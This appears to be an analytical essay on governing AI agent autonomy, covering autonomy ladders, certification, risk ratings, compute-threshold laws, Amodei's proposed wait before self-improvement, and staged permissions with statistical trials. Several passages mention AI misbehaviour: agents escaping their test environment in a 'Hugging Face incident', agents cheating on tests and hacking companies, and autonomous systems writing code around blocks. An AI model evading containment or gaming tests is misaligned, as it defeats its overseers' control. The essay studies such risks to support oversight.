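*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. If the task is a research report, the user at the lowest level is an operator, who plans the work and asks the system for a summary or a search term. At the second level the user is a collaborator, who shares the tasks and can take over at any time. At the third the user is a consultant, who gives advice while the system leads. At the fourth the user is an approver, who is needed only when the system is stuck or about to do something consequential. At the highest level the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but can't otherwise intervene.

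Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a program that can use only a calculator run all day unattended. This distinction is helpful for a staged plan, since developers don't have to give a model more freedom just because it has become more capable.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use a different ladder, based on how much of the program the model controls:

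1. Simple processor: the software displays the model's output and does nothing else with it.
2. Router: the model chooses between paths that a programmer wrote.
3. Tool call: the model chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
4. Multi-step agent: the model also decides what to do next and whether to continue.
5. Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

The two ladders can rank the same systems very differently, as three invented cases illustrate.

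| System | Feng's ladder | Mitchell's ladder |
|---|---|---|
| A model marks refund requests "pay" or "refuse", and software pays at once | Observer (5 of 5) | Router (2 of 5) |
| A coding agent writes and runs programs in a sandbox, and an engineer approves each release | Approver (4 of 5) | Fully autonomous (5 of 5) |
| A travel agent books flights overnight with the user's card | Observer (5 of 5) | Multi-step agent (4 of 5) |

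The refund system has almost no freedom, but nobody will notice if it pays the wrong people all weekend. The coding agent could do something its developers never imagined, but an engineer has a chance to catch it before release. A rule based only on freedom of action or only on human oversight would be too lenient with one of these systems, so a regulator should probably consider both.

Mitchell and colleagues think developers should stop short of full autonomy. At the four lower levels, developers decide which code the system can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous system writes its own code and may find a way around the block. After comparing the benefits and risks of autonomy for 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They also cite a false alarm in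 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

Mitchell and colleagues' conclusion about benefits looks dated if the top level includes every agent that writes and runs code, since programmers now use such agents every day. But their paper also defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and its objection to that is much stronger. The Hugging Face incident illustrates this well, because the harm came from the agents getting out of their test environment. A better rule for the top level would let an agent write any code within limits that the code can't change.

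### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose using certificates to turn their levels of autonomy into a rule. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and evidence that it never exceeds a certain level. The body would run its own tests and, if satisfied, certify the agent for that level. The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, affordances and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them.

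The proposed test starts with the agent working alone. If it fails its tasks, a person helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level of autonomy. A serious flaw is that the test could assign a low level to an incompetent agent that never asks permission. Such an agent will fail when it works alone, but nothing stops it from acting. The certifying body should also check the agent's permissions to see what it can do without approval.

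Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI system. That makes sense for describing groups of agents, but a regulator who wants human control would have to state that the approver must be human.

Companies can already apply the ladder to their own agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines it with twelve other scores, such as whether people can undo the agent's actions and how many systems it can reach. An agent at Feng's top level, or with the worst score in any of the twelve categories, is always rated high-risk, so better scores elsewhere can't offset a dangerous property. The rule for groups of agents is less satisfactory. A group gets the rating of its riskiest member, which can miss risks that come from agents acting together, as with the online shop's three umbrella-pricing programs, each of which did a narrow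 job.

### Making a team justify an agent

These ladders grade an agent that somebody has decided to build. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, would have the team first explain why it needs an agent at all. Before choosing a design, the team fills in a record with six criteria, and the task should meet most of them:

- Nobody can fix the steps or their order in advance.
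- The work depends on interpreting ordinary language or ambiguous information.
- The system has to act across several other systems, beyond producing text.
- People can check progress and notice trouble before it does harm.
- The team can limit the harm, for instance with approvals or reversible actions.
- The team names a measurable advantage over a simpler method, and a plan for checking it.

Any one of four conditions rules out an agent, however many criteria the task meets: a fixed procedure already works well enough, nobody can verify the results, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents only because the design looks neat.

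Arora and colleagues work through two cases. In the first, a hospital wants help preparing patients to go home. One agent would compare medication records, another would deal with insurers and book appointments, and a third would draft instructions for the patient. A coordinating agent would refer conflicts among the three to staff. The project meets all six criteria. The steps vary from patient to patient, the clinical notes need interpretation, and the work spans several computer systems. Staff can see whether the medication lists agree, and nothing becomes final until a clinician signs. The hospital also commits in advance to a target of cutting discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

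The second case is a system that comments on changes to a company's software. Its steps are predictable, its rules are explicit, and it only has to read the changes. Developers can check the comments and delete bad ones, so it meets the criteria for progress and harm. But it fails the other four, the last because an agent would bring little improvement. Arora and colleagues reject the agent and recommend a tool that writes the comments using an ordinary language model with a good prompt.

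The disqualifying condition about high stakes has to apply to the actions the system may take alone, not to the job as a whole. Otherwise it would exclude the hospital case, the paper's own example of a justified agent, because a mistake with medication is high-stakes. The hospital's agents may read charts and compare lists by themselves, and may draft instructions for a clinician to approve. They may never sign a discharge order, change a standing prescription or send instructions to the patient.

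The target is the most useful part of the record, because the hospital can't decide afterwards that a 5% improvement was what it had wanted. But 90 episodes may be too few to tell whether the system meets the target. Suppose delays average 10 hours, with a standard deviation of 10 hours. A system with no effect on delays would appear to reach the 20% target about 3% of the time, which is tolerable, but one that cut delays by exactly 20% would miss it half the time. The hospital should also count harmful errors separately, since faster discharges could hide them.

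Arora and colleagues developed the test with two experienced practitioners and haven't yet tried it on real projects. Teams also judge their own proposals, and a team that wants to build an agent can describe almost any task as open-ended. Even so, the test takes little effort and would prevent teams from building some agents that nobody needs.

### What the laws measure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much the same. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

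These triggers don't depend on a model's agency. Autonomy matters only in SB 53's definition of harms, which includes a model evading its developer's control. Neither law requires a developer to meet requirements before giving a model autonomy. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that safety frameworks, public disclosure and risk assessment recur across state and international rules. These duties are useful, but a developer that fulfils them can still connect its model to a bank account without anyone's permission.

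In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws responded to reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on developers to work together to prevent a catastrophe, which suggests that they didn't expect their laws to be enough.

Computing power is an attractive trigger because developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test yet. Large training runs also need expensive chips, so few companies have to comply. But computing power measures neither ability nor agency.

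Evidence of this came in December, when Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter pointed out that the largest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them.

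Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has favoured a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's proposal would cover companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. It would also require independent testing and let the government block a dangerous release.

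Lowering the line helps for a while. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year:

```
operations needed for the same ability
this year              3 × 10^26
next year              1 × 10^26
in two years           3.3 × 10^25
in three years         1.1 × 10^25
```

At that rate, moving the line from 10^26 to 10^25 gains about two years. Aguirre's proposal has the same problem. His safe harbour for small models would begin at least ten times below his cap, so at 10^26 or lower. If regulators chose 10^26, the developer of a leading model might escape the strictest liability by showing that it used less computing than that. However, Aguirre counts more computing than companies usually do, including what was used to generate training data with another model, so some models would exceed his line but not California's.

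Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of ability than computing power. But as Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of what makes them effective agents. A model could therefore become a much better agent without any change in its pretraining loss.

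Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix the more basic problem. The scaffold that turns a model into an agent needs no training, and the company that adds it may be a small customer with revenue far below $500 million. Computing power is a reasonable way to decide which developers must test their models, but what those models may do should depend instead on the test results and on the powers somebody wants to give them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee agents' actions. Those figures would be more relevant than computing power, provided somebody outside the company checked them.

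### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that would restrict a particular use of autonomy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of the whole field. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable, and a government agency could extend the wait.

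This is a small tool stage for one especially dangerous power. Researchers could study the new model while earlier models continued the work. But the speed limit alone would end on a set date, whether or not the model had passed a test. Amodei's fifth part would add that condition by blocking models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days and has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Two analyses estimate how much such waits would slow AI development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026)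 uses the same group's model, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

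The delays are short because research continues with the last approved model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day offer almost worthless. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near a cliff, and the offer to slowing down to 85.

That criticism is fair if the wait is meant to buy time, but the wait's value for finding faults depends on what testers can discover before it ends. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, about seven weeks passed between the day a team at OpenAI first noticed the agents' messages and the start of the wider investigation. A 60-day wait would just have covered that interval, while a 14-day wait would have ended long before the investigation began.

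### How the rules fail

A developer can get approval for a tool and let someone else turn it into an agent. Under Feng's certificates, Liu's ratings and Arora's record, a system needs a new check when it changes, but somebody has to notice the change. Banks are well placed to notice, because an agent can't spend money without one. If banks accepted payments only from agents with a current certificate, a customer who added a loop to an approved chatbot would find its first payment refused. This wouldn't work for actions that need no gatekeeper, such as posting on a public forum. It would also work less well for models that anyone can download because, as Aguirre notes, people can usually remove their safeguards.

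Small steps can also get around a rule, as with the agent whose spending limit rose by 10% a month. Amodei's wait applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid it by releasing a series of slightly better models. In the estimates for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement. The same remedy would work here, with the law comparing each model to the last one that had gone through a full wait.

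The agency in charge may also lack the means to enforce the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which a federal agency must evaluate advanced models before release. The agency couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. If such an agency had the staff for 10 evaluations a year and developers submitted 20 models, half would be released without evaluation. Requiring approval before release would close this loophole, but agency delays would then cost developers much more, giving them good reason to demand that the agency be properly staffed.

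Rivals who don't comply are the hardest problem. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would need an international agreement. Aguirre's plan includes an agreement under which countries would require chips to report how much computing they do and to stop working without regular permission. Inspectors would need to deal with only a few manufacturers.

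The news about Claude's training makes such an agreement harder to police, as backslashN observed. Aguirre would apply stricter verification to clusters of chips capable of 10^18 operations a second. A cluster just below that speed would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about four months to perform 10^25. As training capable models takes less computation, inspectors will have to watch smaller clusters, which have many more owners.

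A national rule can still do some good even if not every rival cooperates. A hospital that keeps its agents from signing discharge orders protects its own patients, even if hospitals abroad don't do the same. International agreement matters most for the power to build stronger AI, because one careless developer could endanger everyone.

### Stages when agents are already in use

Agents already exist, so people can no longer finish studying tools before anyone builds an agent, but they can still decide which powers each system gets and in what order. A new model can start as a tool even if its predecessor was an agent, and an agent that books flights can remain a tool for medical decisions. LawZero can also still follow its plan to start with a predictor, though many other agents would already exist by the time it built one.

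An accounts department could set up its stages like this:

| Stage | What the assistant may do alone | What sends it back a stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments | Already the lowest stage |
| 2 | Send small payments that the bank can recall | A wrong payment that its checks missed |
| 3 | Send larger payments to known suppliers | The same, or a new model or new permissions |
| Kept for people | Nothing: a person approves new suppliers and transfers that nobody can recall | Not applicable |

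The last column matters as much as the others, because a rule that only lets systems move up leaves no way to undo early mistakes. The company should also write the conditions before it comes to depend on the assistant, while moving it back to an earlier step is still easy. Sytsma's growth model suggests that the pressure to skip a step may be greatest near the top.

Aguirre wants any guarantee about an autonomous system to include a number and a reason to believe it. For ordinary errors, a trial can supply both. If an assistant makes no serious error in n independent cases, the company can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n:

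```
highest acceptable error rate     error-free cases needed
1 in 100                                   300
1 in 1,000                               3,000
1 in 10,000                             30,000
```

A company that handles 100 payments a week could finish the shortest trial in three weeks, but the longest would take almost six years. Trials are therefore a good basis for granting powers where an occasional mistake is tolerable. Where a single mistake could be ruinous, the company needs a different kind of evidence or a person who approves each action. A trial also can't rule out that the assistant behaves well only while the payments are small.

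The count restarts with every new model, because the old results came from a different network. If the company replaces its model every three months, the assistant will handle about 1,300 payments between replacements. Even a perfect record would show only that its error rate is below about 1 in 430. The company would have to keep the same model for longer, or pool its results with other companies that use that model, to grant more autonomy based on a trial.
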